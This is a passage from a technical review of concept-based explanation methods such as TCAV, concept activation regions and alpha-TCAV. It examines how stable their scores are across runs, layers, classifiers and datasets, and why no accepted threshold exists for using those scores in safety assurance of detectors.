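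Motzkus and colleagues acknowledge that the projection breaks conservation, but regard it as a reasonable filter that removes information unrelated to the concept. The toy detector with a head unit and a legs unit is a reason for more caution. Its logit was 5 times the head unit's output, yet its CAV for "legs" was (0.6, 0.8). If a head is visible, the relevances of the two units are (5, 0). An ordinary geometric projection onto the CAV changes them to (1.8, 2.4), so the legs unit now has the larger relevance even though it has no influence on the output. A CAV that absorbs a correlated concept can therefore distort the heatmap as well as the score.

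Motzkus and colleagues ran their tests on two common detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, using concepts from the Broden collection. They measured what share of the positive relevance fell inside a concept's labelled region, and whether removing the most relevant pixels weakened the detection. For "wheel", the heatmaps clearly concentrated on wheels, whereas ordinary LRP highlighted the whole vehicle. Across concepts, the results varied considerably with how the concept vector was obtained, and the heatmaps were convincing only when a linear direction in the chosen layer captured the concept. They note that no best practice exists for applying LRP to detectors, so analysts must use their own judgement to choose the rules.

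### Concepts that no single direction captures

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect a network to arrange a concept along one direction, because training rewards it for separating classes, and it never sees the concept labels. Their example is a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose the activations of the four classes cluster around the corners of a square:

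| Class | Activation | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can recognise every class, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The average activation is (0, 0) for both groups, so a CAV computed as the difference between the averages has no direction, even though the layer clearly distinguishes the two groups.

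A concept activation region (CAR) replaces the direction with an area. Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier that judges an activation by its distance from the labelled examples, so its boundary can curve or enclose several clusters. The region $\mathcal{R}_C$ is everything that the classifier assigns to the concept. Their equivalent of the TCAV score is

$$\mathrm{TCAR}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : f_l(x)\in\mathcal{R}_C\}\big|}{|X_k|},$$

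the fraction of a class's inputs whose activations lie inside the region.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The curved boundaries recognised concepts in new examples substantially more accurately than CAVs did, especially in the later layers. The correlations between the scores and the true proportion of each class that shows the concept were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for TCAR, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. They conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully.

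That conclusion holds for the association in the data. TCAR improves the measurement of whether a layer encodes a concept, but its formula includes neither the model's output nor its gradient, so it cannot show whether the model uses the concept. If 90% of pedestrians in a test set have visible legs and a layer encodes legs well, the TCAR score for "legs" will be about 0.9 even if the detector ignores them. TCAV is meant to measure use, so its lower correlation with the proportion of images containing the concept does not prove it wrong.

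The medical example in the same paper has this limitation too. A network that predicted deaths from prostate cancer encoded the grades doctors use, and the concept classifiers recognised each grade with 90% to 100% accuracy. But doctors compute the grade from two scores that the network received as inputs, so we would expect a layer to still contain the information. Crabbé and van der Schaar also used straight boundaries for this test, and these were evidently enough.

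A method by Bai and colleagues keeps both the curved boundary and the output. It replaces the fixed direction of the CAV with the gradient of a learned concept function, which can point in a different direction for every input. This method requires more from the model than TCAR does, because it again needs the gradient of the output. Developers who can retrain a network can also build in a layer that represents the concepts explicitly.

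### Methods that need only inputs and outputs

An analyst cannot use activations or gradients with closed models and random forests. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, derive scores that need only the model's answers and a concept label for each example. They start from three axioms: a concept's total influence is the sum of its influence on single examples; splitting one example into two identical ones with the same total probability does not change the score; and the score is high when the model's answer and the concept label agree.

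Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the model reports the class and −1 if it doesn't, and $c(x)$ be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. Two of the resulting measures are

$$M_{\text{class}}=\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\mid h(x)=1\big],\qquad M_{\text{concept}}=\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\mid c(x)=1\big].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples that meet the condition. Feng and colleagues interpret $M_{\text{class}}$ as how necessary the concept is for the prediction and $M_{\text{concept}}$ as how sufficient it is.

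Calculating $M_{\text{class}}$ and $M_{\text{concept}}$ takes no training and works for any model. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in 40 of 100 images, and legs are visible in 36 of those 40. Then $M_{\text{class}}$ is (36 − 4)/40 = 0.8. If legs are visible in 45 of the 100 images, the detector reported a pedestrian in 36 of those 45 but not in the other 9, so $M_{\text{concept}}$ is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6.

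Feng and colleagues used the measures to compare a random forest with a logistic regression, a linear classifier. TCAV could not have made this comparison. Both models had an accuracy of 87%, but for "cat", the forest had higher values for "tail", "torso" and "leg", and the regression had a higher value for "eye".

The "necessity" and "sufficiency" measures describe how often a concept and an answer occur together in a dataset, which is less than their names suggest. The toy detector that responds only to heads would get a high value for "legs" in any collection where most people appear in full. Two models that give the same answers on the test images always get the same values, even if one relies on heads and the other on legs. The measures therefore avoid the regrouping problem of AttnLRP, but they also cannot show that the two models work differently.

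Feng and colleagues prove that the class-conditioned measure is close to a version of TCAV that averages sensitivities at the last layer. However, their theorem guarantees a difference below 0.1 only if every activation of the class is within about 3 degrees of the class's weight vector. Few real networks are likely to meet this condition, so the theorem is weak support for using the measure in place of TCAV.

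The concept labels also need to be correct. Feng and colleagues labelled images automatically by asking a model that describes pictures 11 differently worded questions. With the strictest of three cut-offs, the labels were right in 81% of cases, and the model found 77% of the concepts present.

Changing the input provides stronger evidence than observing what occurs together. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) uses this approach to audit systems that already produce concept outputs. The method alters regions of an image, records how each concept output shifts, and gives more weight to alterations that stay close to the original. It then fits a surrogate model that predicts the shifts from the altered regions, which shows where in the image a concept output comes from.

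Mollapour and colleagues applied it to photographs of the retina and compared concepts from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, with concepts from a model trained on images and text. MedSAM's concepts were better located, and the surrogate explained about 85% of the variance in their shifts. The other model's concepts were more stable under some kinds of image defects. In both models, some concepts were more reliable than others.

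An audit of this kind can establish that the output "blood vessel" depends on blood vessels, but not that a diagnosis depends on that output. A closed pedestrian detector has no output for the concept "legs", so an analyst would first need a second model that does, and would then be auditing that model instead of the detector.

### Impossible, unfinished and unvalidated combinations

| Method and model | Status | What is missing |
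|---|---|---|
| TCAV or CRP on a closed model | Impossible for the customer | Activations, weights and gradients |
| TCAV on a random forest | Impossible in principle | Layers and a gradient |
| One CAV for a concept in opposite clusters | Impossible in principle | A direction that separates the examples |
| DynamicLRP on Mamba or Wav2Vec2 | Implementation incomplete | Rules for two operations |
| DynamicLRP on the speech model Whisper or on Llama 3.2 | Rules complete, results unvalidated | A test of the relevances |
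| AttnLRP relevances of hidden units | Runs, hardly validated | Tests on more than a few chosen neurons |
| CAV projection in object detectors | Runs, validated on two detectors | A test in which the reliance on a concept is known |

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the relevance that passes through the other main component, the multilayer perceptron blocks. An analyst would still have received a score for every word, so the omission could have been hard to notice.

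Unvalidated combinations of method and architecture carry the greatest risk for an assurance case, because the output doesn't show whether a relevance score is sound. Analysts can already run some checks. If the relevances suggest that a unit for "legs" raises the pedestrian logit, the analyst can switch off that unit alone and see whether the logit falls. This test doesn't prove that the unit stands for legs, and the altered activations may be unlike any that real images produce, but an unchanged logit would be a reason to distrust the relevance.

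## How far the scores change when the analysis is repeated

Wenkmann and Garreau warn that practitioners can get contradictory TCAV results from one model and one concept. Suppose two assessors examine the same pedestrian detector for the concept "legs" and obtain scores of 0.7 and 0.5. By convention, 0.7 means that legs mostly raise the output, and 0.5 means that they are neutral. Because the network is the same, the difference must come from how the assessors ran the analyses.

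Assessors can differ in the random comparison images they draw, the classifier they use to fit the CAV, the layer they pick, and the dataset of concept examples and test images they work with. Averaging over many runs reduces only the variation due to the random draw, because an assessor who always uses the same classifier, layer and dataset repeats their effects in every run. CRP has no random draw, so the same network, image, propagation rules and channels always give the same relevance, although a different assessor may choose other rules or channels.

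### Random comparison images

Wenkmann and Garreau measure a CAV's variability by adding up the variances of its entries over repeated draws of the random images. If $v_j$ is the $j$-th entry of the CAV and $N$ is the number of random images, their main result is

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(v_j)\approx\frac{c}{N},$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the layer and the classifier. This is easiest to see for a CAV computed as the difference between the average concept activation and the average random activation. The average of $N$ independent draws has $1/N$ of the variance of a single draw, so ten times as many random images give a tenth of the variance.

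They prove the same rate for logistic regression and other classifiers, with a fixed set of concept examples and a growing number $N$ of random ones. For logistic regression, the proof assumes that the CAV converges to a fixed direction as $N$ grows. Their experiments used between 10 and 300 random examples per CAV and covered images, text and tables, as well as models that combine images with text. The variance fell roughly as predicted, and differences of averages followed the $1/N$ curve most closely.

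A sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV with a gradient that does not depend on the random images, so the sensitivity's variance also falls as $1/N$. But the TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, and Wenkmann and Garreau found that the score's variance often fell at first and then levelled off. They suspect that images with sensitivities close to zero cause the levelling off.

In a hypothetical class of 1,000 images, 600 have a clearly positive sensitivity along the direction to which the CAV converges, 200 have a clearly negative one, and 200 have a sensitivity of exactly zero. Any CAV fitted from real examples deviates a little from that direction. If the 200 borderline images have similar gradients, the deviation pushes all of their sensitivities above zero or all of them below it, so the score is either 0.8 or 0.6. Using more random images shrinks the deviation, but even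 a small deviation moves the score to one of these two values. If the signs of the 200 sensitivities varied independently, the changes would largely cancel out, and the score would usually stay within about 0.01 of 0.7.

The strength of this plateau depends on the classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves to the measured variances, and the table gives some of their results as standard deviations of a single TCAV score. If the variance fell as $1/N$, going from 10 to 300 random examples would divide the standard deviation by about 5.5.

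| Network and layer | Method for the CAV | 10 random examples | 300 random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, layer 2 | Logistic regression | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| ResNet50, layer 2 | Difference of averages | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | Logistic regression | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | Difference of averages | 0.21 | 0.04 |

For BERT with logistic regression, using thirty times as many random examples reduced the standard deviation by only about a third. With differences of averages, it fell by the full factor of 5.5, so the plateau, though common, is not inevitable. The two methods converge to different directions, and an input that is borderline for one may not be borderline for the other.

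The usual remedy is to compute the score with several independently drawn random sets and report the mean. The mean of $s$ independent runs has $1/s$ the variance of a single score, whether or not the single-score variance levels off as the random sets grow. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with moderately sized random sets for a stable TCAV score, but one large set for a stable CAV.

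### How often one image changes its vote

Schnoor and colleagues describe the same problem with a simple model. For a fixed image, they treat the sensitivity $S_N$ as a normally distributed quantity,

$$S_N\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\mu,\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right),$$

where $N$ is now the number of all examples behind the CAV, $\mu$ is the average sensitivity over repeated analyses, and $\sigma/\sqrt N$ is its standard error, the typical distance between one analysis and that average. The probability that the image counts as a positive vote is then

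$$\Pr(S_N>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If $\mu$ is 0.4 standard errors above zero, $\Phi(0.4)$ is about 0.66, so about 34% of repetitions give the opposite sign. Adding examples shrinks the standard error, which makes the sign more consistent only if $\mu$ is not zero.

| Examples used | Weak positive influence: distance from zero in standard errors | Opposite sign | No influence: negative sign |
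|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 0.4 | 34% | 50% |
| $4N$ | 0.8 | 21% | 50% |
| $16N$ | 1.6 | 5% | 50% |
| $64N$ | 3.2 | 0.07% | 50% |

An assessor with 120 examples would need almost 2,000 to reduce the error rate for this weak influence to 5%. For an image on which the concept has no influence, the score is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many examples the assessor collects.

If a network ends in an affine map, all images of a class have the same sensitivity at the penultimate layer, so their sensitivities change sign together. If the mean sensitivity were 0.4 standard errors above zero, the class score would be 1 in about two thirds of repetitions and 0 in the rest.

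In the model, averaging over runs also has a side effect. An analyst who divides a fixed set of examples among $s$ CAVs has fewer examples for each, so each CAV is noisier and the average vote moves towards 0.5. For an image whose mean sensitivity is 2 standard errors above zero with all the examples in one CAV, the expected vote is 0.98. With 5 CAVs it is 0.81, and with 20 CAVs it is 0.67. Two assessors with the same network and examples could therefore report systematically different scores if one split the examples into more subsets.

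### Replacing the yes-or-no vote with a graded one

α-TCAV, the method that Schnoor and colleagues propose, fits a single CAV on all the examples and lets each image cast a vote between 0 and 1. It has four steps:

1. Compute the sensitivity $S(x)$ for each image in the class, as in ordinary TCAV.
2. Estimate the standard error $\tau(x)$ of each sensitivity.
3. Divide the two to obtain $t(x)=S(x)/\tau(x)$, the distance from zero in standard errors.
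4. Turn this distance into a vote and average the votes over the $m$ images of the class:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\big(\kappa\,t(x_i)\big).$$

The number $\kappa$ controls how sharply the vote changes around zero. A very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary TCAV score, and a $\kappa$ near 0 makes every vote about 0.5.

The standard error is easy to calculate for a CAV based on the difference of averages, provided the analyst doesn't rescale it. The analyst takes the gradient for image $x$ and computes its dot product with the activation of every example. If these dot products have the variance $V_r$ among the $n_r$ random examples and $V_c$ among the $n_c$ concept examples, then

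$$\tau(x)^2=\frac{V_r}{n_r}+\frac{V_c}{n_c}.$$

The second term does not shrink when the analyst adds random images. With equal variances and 60 examples of each kind, increasing the random images from 60 to 6,000 only about halves $\tau(x)^2$. Reducing it much further requires more labelled pictures of legs. Repeated runs that redraw the random images but reuse the same 60 leg pictures do not capture this part of the uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of leg pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed in a separate experiment that larger concept sets generally give more stable CAVs.

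Schnoor and colleagues highlight two values of $\kappa$. The first, $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, which they write as α\*, reproduces the average score expected from splitting the examples among $s$ CAVs. The score's variance is never larger than that of the split version, and for a neutral concept it is about a third smaller. The second value is $\kappa=1$, or α†. If the analyst starts with no preference for any value of $\mu$, this setting makes $\Phi(t)$ the probability that $\mu$ is positive, given the observed sensitivity. The class score is then the expected share of images on which moving along the CAV raises the output.

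The five zebra images in the toy example of a TCAV score had sensitivities between −0.44 and 1.00. For simplicity, we assume that each sensitivity has a standard error of 0.2. We also assume that α\* should imitate five CAVs, so its $\kappa$ is 0.5.

| Image | Sensitivity | Standard errors from zero | Ordinary vote | α† vote | α\* vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
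| 2 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −0.44 | −2.2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Class score | | | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

If the sensitivity of image 4 changed to −0.06, the ordinary score would fall to 0.60, but the α† score would fall only to 0.65 and the α\* score to 0.63.

Under the Gaussian model, the four approaches also differ in how much an image's vote varies between repetitions. For a mean sensitivity 0.4 standard errors above zero and $s=5$, the model gives these values:

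| Method | Average vote | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV, one CAV | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary TCAV, average over five smaller CAVs | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| α\* | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| α† | 0.61 | 0.28 |

The α† vote thus varies more than the average over five CAVs, but it stays further from 0.5 when the evidence favors one side. Schnoor and colleagues therefore argue against splitting the examples. Their argument is convincing for an analyst willing to use graded votes. An analyst who has to report ordinary TCAV scores must still choose between a noisy score from one CAV and a steadier average that lies closer to 0.5.

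### What the probability reading assumes

The α† score is a probability only if the sensitivity is approximately normal over repeated draws and the analyst knows its standard error. Normality is more plausible with hundreds of examples than with twenty, and in practice the standard error is estimated from the same examples. The guarantee that α\* has no larger variance than the split version also depends on using the true covariance of the CAV, and may fail when that covariance is estimated.

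Because the α† vote treats all values of $\mu$ as equally plausible in advance, it is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 when a concept's true influence on an image is exactly zero. It will therefore exceed 0.95 in 5% of repetitions for such a concept. An assessor who reads 0.95 as near-certainty that legs help is assuming that they have some influence.

The probability refers to the direction of the CAV. If the CAV for "legs" is also influenced by heads, an α† score of 0.99 means that moving along this mixed direction almost certainly raises the pedestrian output.

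### Results on bird images

Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They trained a nonlinear classifier on fixed features from a pretrained ResNet-18, using three random seeds. They redrew the examples for the CAV 250 times for ten attributes, ten bird classes and totals of 40, 160 and 400 examples.

Ordinary TCAV was consistently the most variable method, and α\* had the lowest variance while closely matching the average over five CAVs. The variance of every method, including ordinary TCAV, fell as the number of examples $N$ grew, though generally more slowly than $1/N$. This is more encouraging than the claim in the paper's introduction that more data does not help for weak or neutral concepts. Under the Gaussian model, the sign of a sensitivity stays random however much data is used only if the sensitivity is exactly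 zero, and many sensitivities in a class of real images are small but not zero.

Testing whether the graded votes worked as probabilities required a correct answer for each image. This answer came from a reference CAV fitted on a larger, separate set of examples. The reference had two versions. The pooled version subtracts the average of all birds without an attribute from the average of all birds with it. The balanced version makes this comparison within each species and then averages over species, so the attribute's direction reflects less of the difference between species such as gulls and sparrows.

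α† gave the best probabilities overall when measured against the pooled reference, while α\* was generally more reliable against the balanced one. The share of images with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two references. For some of the graded methods, the error against the balanced reference rose slightly with more examples, because the scores were converging towards the pooled reference. Graded votes barely changed the ranking of concepts, so an analyst who uses TCAV only to find the most influential concept gains little from them.

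### Choice of classifier and layer

Aslam and colleagues attribute much of the variation between runs and layers to the SVM, because a few unusual random images near its boundary can change the CAV's direction. An average depends a little on every example, so they use SignalCAV, which reduces to the difference between the two groups' averages when each example either has the concept or lacks it.

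Their clearest example is a network trained to distinguish blond from non-blond hair in celebrity portraits. They computed TCAV scores for the concept "necktie" and the class "non-blond", using 30 CAVs per layer. The table shows the means and standard deviations of these scores for DenseNet121.

| Layer | SVM | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer 13 | 0.941 ± 0.146 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
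| Dense layer 14 | 0.988 ± 0.053 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Dense layer 15 | 0.521 ± 0.401 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Dense layer 16 | 0.452 ± 0.340 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Penultimate layer | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |

An assessor who chose layer 14 and an SVM would conclude that neckties strongly influence the model towards "non-blond". The same assessor would find no consistent influence two layers later, and the strongest possible influence at the penultimate layer.

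A result from Inception, another image network, shows the cause. At the last layer before the network averages over image positions, the SVM score was 0.533 ± 0.507. Only the averaging and an affine map follow this layer, so each CAV's score must be 0 or 1, and the reported figures match 16 scores of 1 and 14 of 0. After the averaging step, all 30 scores were 1. The network only averages between these two layers, so its reliance on neckties cannot have changed, and the disagreement must come from the CAVs.

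With the difference of averages, these two layers always agree if the analyst uses the same examples at both, since averaging over positions and then over images gives the same result as the reverse order. Agreement with earlier layers is more informative because the network does further nonlinear processing in between.

To compare a layer $l$ with the penultimate layer $p$ over a set of concepts $\mathcal C$, Aslam and colleagues use

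$$A(l,p)=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\big|\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,l}-\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,p}\big| .$$

A value of 1 means identical scores. If the penultimate scores are all 0 or 1, a layer that gave 0.5 for every concept would reach 0.5, so lower values mean that the two layers tend to contradict each other. Some of the results, selected to show the range:

| Network and layer | Dataset | Difference of averages | SVM |
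|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, layer 9 | Toxic comments | 1.000 | 0.440 |
| ResNet50, layer 4.1 | Skin lesions | 0.998 | 0.735 |
| ResNet50, layer 4.1 | ImageNet | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| ResNet50, layer 3.4 | ImageNet | 0.244 | 0.443 |
| DenseNet121, dense layer 16 | Celebrity portraits | 0.200 | 0.515 |

On most datasets, the difference of averages gave more consistent results across layers than the SVM, but on ImageNet the SVM was more consistent at 9 of the 15 layers tested. Aslam and colleagues suggest that a difference of averages may give an inferior CAV when the classification task is complex, and they recommend SVMs for such cases. Following that advice is risky in an assurance case, because if an assessor tries both classifiers and keeps the one with more consistent results, the scores will look more certain than they are. The assessor can avoid this by choosing the classifier before seeing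 any scores.

The difference of averages has a more consistent advantage in repeated runs at one layer, where its scores had a lower average standard deviation than the SVM's in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. Its scores still sometimes varied widely. For skin lesions in DenseNet121, the standard deviation was 0.229, compared with 0.314 for the SVM, so a single score could easily be off by 0.2 even with the steadier method.

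Wenkmann and Garreau tested smaller choices in fitting a logistic regression, using a network that predicts income from tabular data. Changing the starting values made almost no difference. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, made the CAVs more stable, and the scaling of the activations strongly affected how much the sensitivities varied. They conclude that the random images are the main source of instability and that the settings mostly determine its size. This is compatible with Aslam and colleagues' finding, since a classifier can amplify or dampen the effect of the same random draw.

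Nicolson, Schut and colleagues examined the differences between layers more directly in *Explaining Explainability* (2025). According to Wenkmann and Garreau's summary, a concept's CAVs are inconsistent across layers, entangled with the CAVs of related concepts, and dependent on where the concept appears in the image. This dependence on position matters for a pedestrian detector because legs are usually near the bottom of a photograph, and a CAV fitted on such photographs may represent legs poorly when somebody stands on a raised kerb or a flight of steps.

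Some disagreement between layers may also be real. Sensitivity at an early layer includes everything the network does with the concept afterwards, while sensitivity at a late layer includes only what the remaining layers do with it. Two perfectly fitted CAVs at different layers could therefore give different scores, which makes it hard to justify averaging over layers in the same way as over random draws. It is more informative to report each layer's score and explain in advance which one the safety claim refers to.

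### Why a stable score can still be wrong

The score of 1.000 ± 0.000 for "necktie" does not establish that the network relies on neckties. Aslam and colleagues take it as a sign that the CAV points in the right direction, because 99.35% of the blond people in the dataset wear no necktie, and a network could have learned that association as a shortcut. But in this dataset the CAV for "necktie" can also pick up other features of male faces, such as beards. If the network associates those features with "non-blond", they alone would produce an equally high and stable score.

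Repeating the analysis can only reveal errors that vary between runs, and the influence of correlated concepts is the same in every run. The toy detector that responds only to heads is an extreme case. With pictures of mostly complete pedestrians, every repetition gives "legs" a score of 1, so the standard deviation is 0 even though the conclusion that the detector responds to legs is false.

### Changing the dataset

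Analysts can change the examples that define the concept or the images on which they compute the sensitivities. The evidence on changing the concept examples is unfavourable. Wenkmann and Garreau cite 2023 work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which CAVs for the same concept sometimes pointed in clearly different directions when fitted on different image collections. The bird experiments showed a milder form of this, in which reweighting species within one collection changed many signs.

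In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the second kind of change on skin lesion images. They trained 16 model designs on each of three datasets, producing 48 models that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. The datasets' images differ in technical properties such as contrast and brightness. They computed TCAV scores for each model with test images from its own dataset and from the other two.

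The eight concepts came from a checklist that dermatologists use and included irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil. Each pairing of concept and model had 20 CAVs, fitted by logistic regression on a separate, annotated dataset. These classifiers recognised the concepts moderately well on unseen images from that dataset, with an average F1 score of 0.705, compared with about 0.5 for classifiers trained on random labels. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found.

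With eight concepts, two classes and 20 repetitions, each model has 320 TCAV scores per test dataset. Schwinghammer and colleagues average these into concept detection scores after reversing some of the values. Irregular streaks indicate melanoma, so a TCAV score of 0.9 for the class "melanoma" counts as 0.9, and a score of 0.1 for "mole" also counts as 0.9. A value of 1 always means that the concepts influence the output in the direction a dermatologist would expect.

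These condensed scores differed only slightly between a model's own dataset and the others. Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that TCAV is largely unaffected by such technical shifts. The range of models supports this for condensed scores, but an average over concepts can hide opposite changes. If the score for irregular streaks rose by 0.3 and that for the veil fell by 0.3, the average would stay the same, but a safety claim about streaks would be affected.

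The scores may also have been stable because the CAVs came from a layer close to the output, just after the last convolutional layer. If only an affine map follows such a layer, changing the test images cannot change the score. With nonlinear layers after it, the images can affect the score, but possibly not much. Every CAV also came from the same annotated dataset, so the study does not show what would happen if another hospital supplied the examples of irregular streaks.

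### Stability measures for object detectors

The same problems arise in detector layers with many positions and units. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, adapted concept analysis to convolutional detectors and proposed a stability measure. It combines how well a concept vector separates examples with the concept from those without it and how consistent the vector is across repetitions. Combining them is sensible because a vector can be consistent and still fail to detect its concept, such as legs.

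They found that concept vectors became more stable when the analyst first aggregated the activations into fewer dimensions, for example by combining values across positions. Combining positions discards the concept's location, which is a drawback for a detector. They also found that the gradients used to compute sensitivities were less stable in shallow layers, and they advise smoothing them there. In these layers, a stable CAV is not enough for a stable score, because small changes to the image can alter the gradient and flip the sign of the sensitivity.

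## Why there is no accepted threshold for a sufficient score

Suppose an assessor chooses a classifier, a layer and a dataset, repeats the analysis many times, and gets a stable TCAV score of 0.8 for "legs". The assessor must still justify in the assurance case why 0.8 is enough.

Engineers on safe.trAIn, a German research project on the safety of a driverless regional train, used TCAV to check which concepts their perception models had learned. In *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) lists the lack of clear guidelines for interpreting the scores and setting reasonable thresholds as one of TCAV's drawbacks, along with its cost and its incompatibility with some models.

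The project drew conclusions from the scores anyway. Zeller reports that a model that classifies tracks had learned all the basic concepts. For the class "obstacle", the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" were both relevant in one layer and had identical scores. Zeller takes this as a sign that the class depends on a common context. That may be right, but two concepts can also have identical scores because both have reached the maximum of 1.

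### The significance test that comes with TCAV

TCAV does include a statistical test, which Kim and colleagues use to rule out meaningless CAVs. They fit the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images and apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores:

$$t=\frac{\bar x-0.5}{s/\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean score, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of runs. If $t$ is far enough from zero, they reject the hypothesis that the true mean is 0.5 and treat the concept as significantly related to the class. All the results in their paper passed this test.

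Suppose the mean score for "legs" is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.1. At the usual 5% significance level, $t$ must exceed about 2.05 for 30 runs and about 1.96 for 500.

| Runs | $t$ for a mean of 0.51 | Significant? | Lowest mean above 0.5 that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 | no | 0.537 |
| 100 | 1.00 | no | 0.520 |
| 500 | 2.24 | yes | 0.509 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | yes | 0.502 |

Kim and colleagues also halve the significance level because they test two hypotheses. At that stricter level, the result from 500 runs narrowly misses significance, but 510 runs with the same mean and standard deviation would reach it.

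An acceptance threshold should depend on what the network has to do. Here the lowest passing score depends on how much computing time the analyst uses, because with enough runs almost any deviation from 0.5 becomes statistically significant. The test can show that a deviation is probably not due to the random draw, but not that it is large enough to matter.

The number of runs could change the conclusion that Aslam and colleagues drew from their necktie scores. In the last dense layer of DenseNet121, the SVM gave a mean score of 0.452 with a standard deviation of 0.340 over 30 runs, so $t$ is −0.77, and they mark the result as not significant. If 500 runs had the same mean and standard deviation, $t$ would be −3.16, and the analyst would report that neckties significantly lower the "non-blond" output, the opposite of the result at the penultimate layer.

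A significant result can also support the wrong conclusion about a required concept. Because the test is two-sided, a mean of 0.3 can pass as easily as a mean of 0.7, even though it indicates that legs count against a pedestrian classification. A concept with no effect scores 0, which is as far from 0.5 as a score can be, so unless the analyst checks the sensitivities, a list of "significant" concepts could include one that the network ignores.

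The test works even less well for claims that a detector does not rely on something, such as painted stripes. An analyst who wants a non-significant result can do fewer runs. With 30 runs and a mean of 0.51, the 95% confidence interval extends from 0.473 to 0.547. To claim that stripes don't matter, the analyst would have to show that this whole interval lies within a range of negligible values, and somebody would have to set another threshold to define that range.

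### Dependent runs and many concepts

The t-test assumes the runs are independent. If the analyst draws the random images from a limited collection, the same images appear in several runs and the scores become correlated. Runs that reuse the same 60 pictures of legs also share any error those pictures cause, so the test can support a claim about those pictures but not about legs in general.

Even a small correlation matters when there are many runs. If every pair of scores has the correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is approximately

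$$\frac{s^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

For 500 runs and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor in brackets is 5.99. The 500 runs contain about as much information as 83 independent ones, and $t$ falls from 2.24 to 0.91. In this example, adding more runs could never raise $t$ above 1. If an analyst ignored the correlation, the calculated $t$ would grow without limit as runs were added.

Drawing separate examples for each run removes this problem, but it requires either far more labelled pictures or fewer pictures for each CAV. The analyst could instead estimate the correlation between runs and report the effective number of runs.

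The lowest passing score also depends on how many tests the assessor runs. Testing 10 concepts for 5 classes at 4 layers requires 200 tests. If none of the concepts had any influence and every true mean were 0.5, about 10 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The correction for two hypotheses is far too small for 200 tests. Dividing the 5% level by 200 would make false alarms rare, but with 30 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, it would raise the lowest passing mean from 0.537 to about 0.576. A concept with a mean of 0.55 would then pass if the assessor tested it alone but fail as part of the larger assessment, even though the network and the score were the same.

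A threshold also needs a rule for combining results across layers. If an assessor accepts a concept when at least one of four layers gives a significant result, and the layers are independent, a concept with no influence has a 19% chance of passing. Requiring significance in all four layers would almost eliminate such errors, but would reject concepts that the network forms only in its later layers. The assurance case therefore has to specify the rule before anyone sees the results.

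### Why a TCAV score of 0.8 does not mean "80% learned"

A score of 0.8 means that the sensitivity is positive for 80% of the images in a class. Reading it as "80% learned" would require a scale on which 0 means not learned, 1 means fully learned, and equal steps represent equal progress, and the TCAV scale doesn't have these properties. Its neutral point is 0.5 by convention, so someone could just as well subtract the 20% of images with negative sensitivity from the 80% with positive sensitivity and report "60% learned". Neither percentage would measure how well the detector finds people by their legs.

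A toy detector shows how far the score and performance can diverge. It reports a pedestrian whenever its logit is above 0. One of its units outputs 1 if legs are visible, and the test set consists of people with only their legs visible.

- In version A, the logit is −3 plus 1 times the output of the legs unit. For every person in the test set it is −2, so the detector misses them all.
- In version B, the logit is −3 plus 5 times the output of the legs unit. It is 2 for every person, so the detector finds them all.

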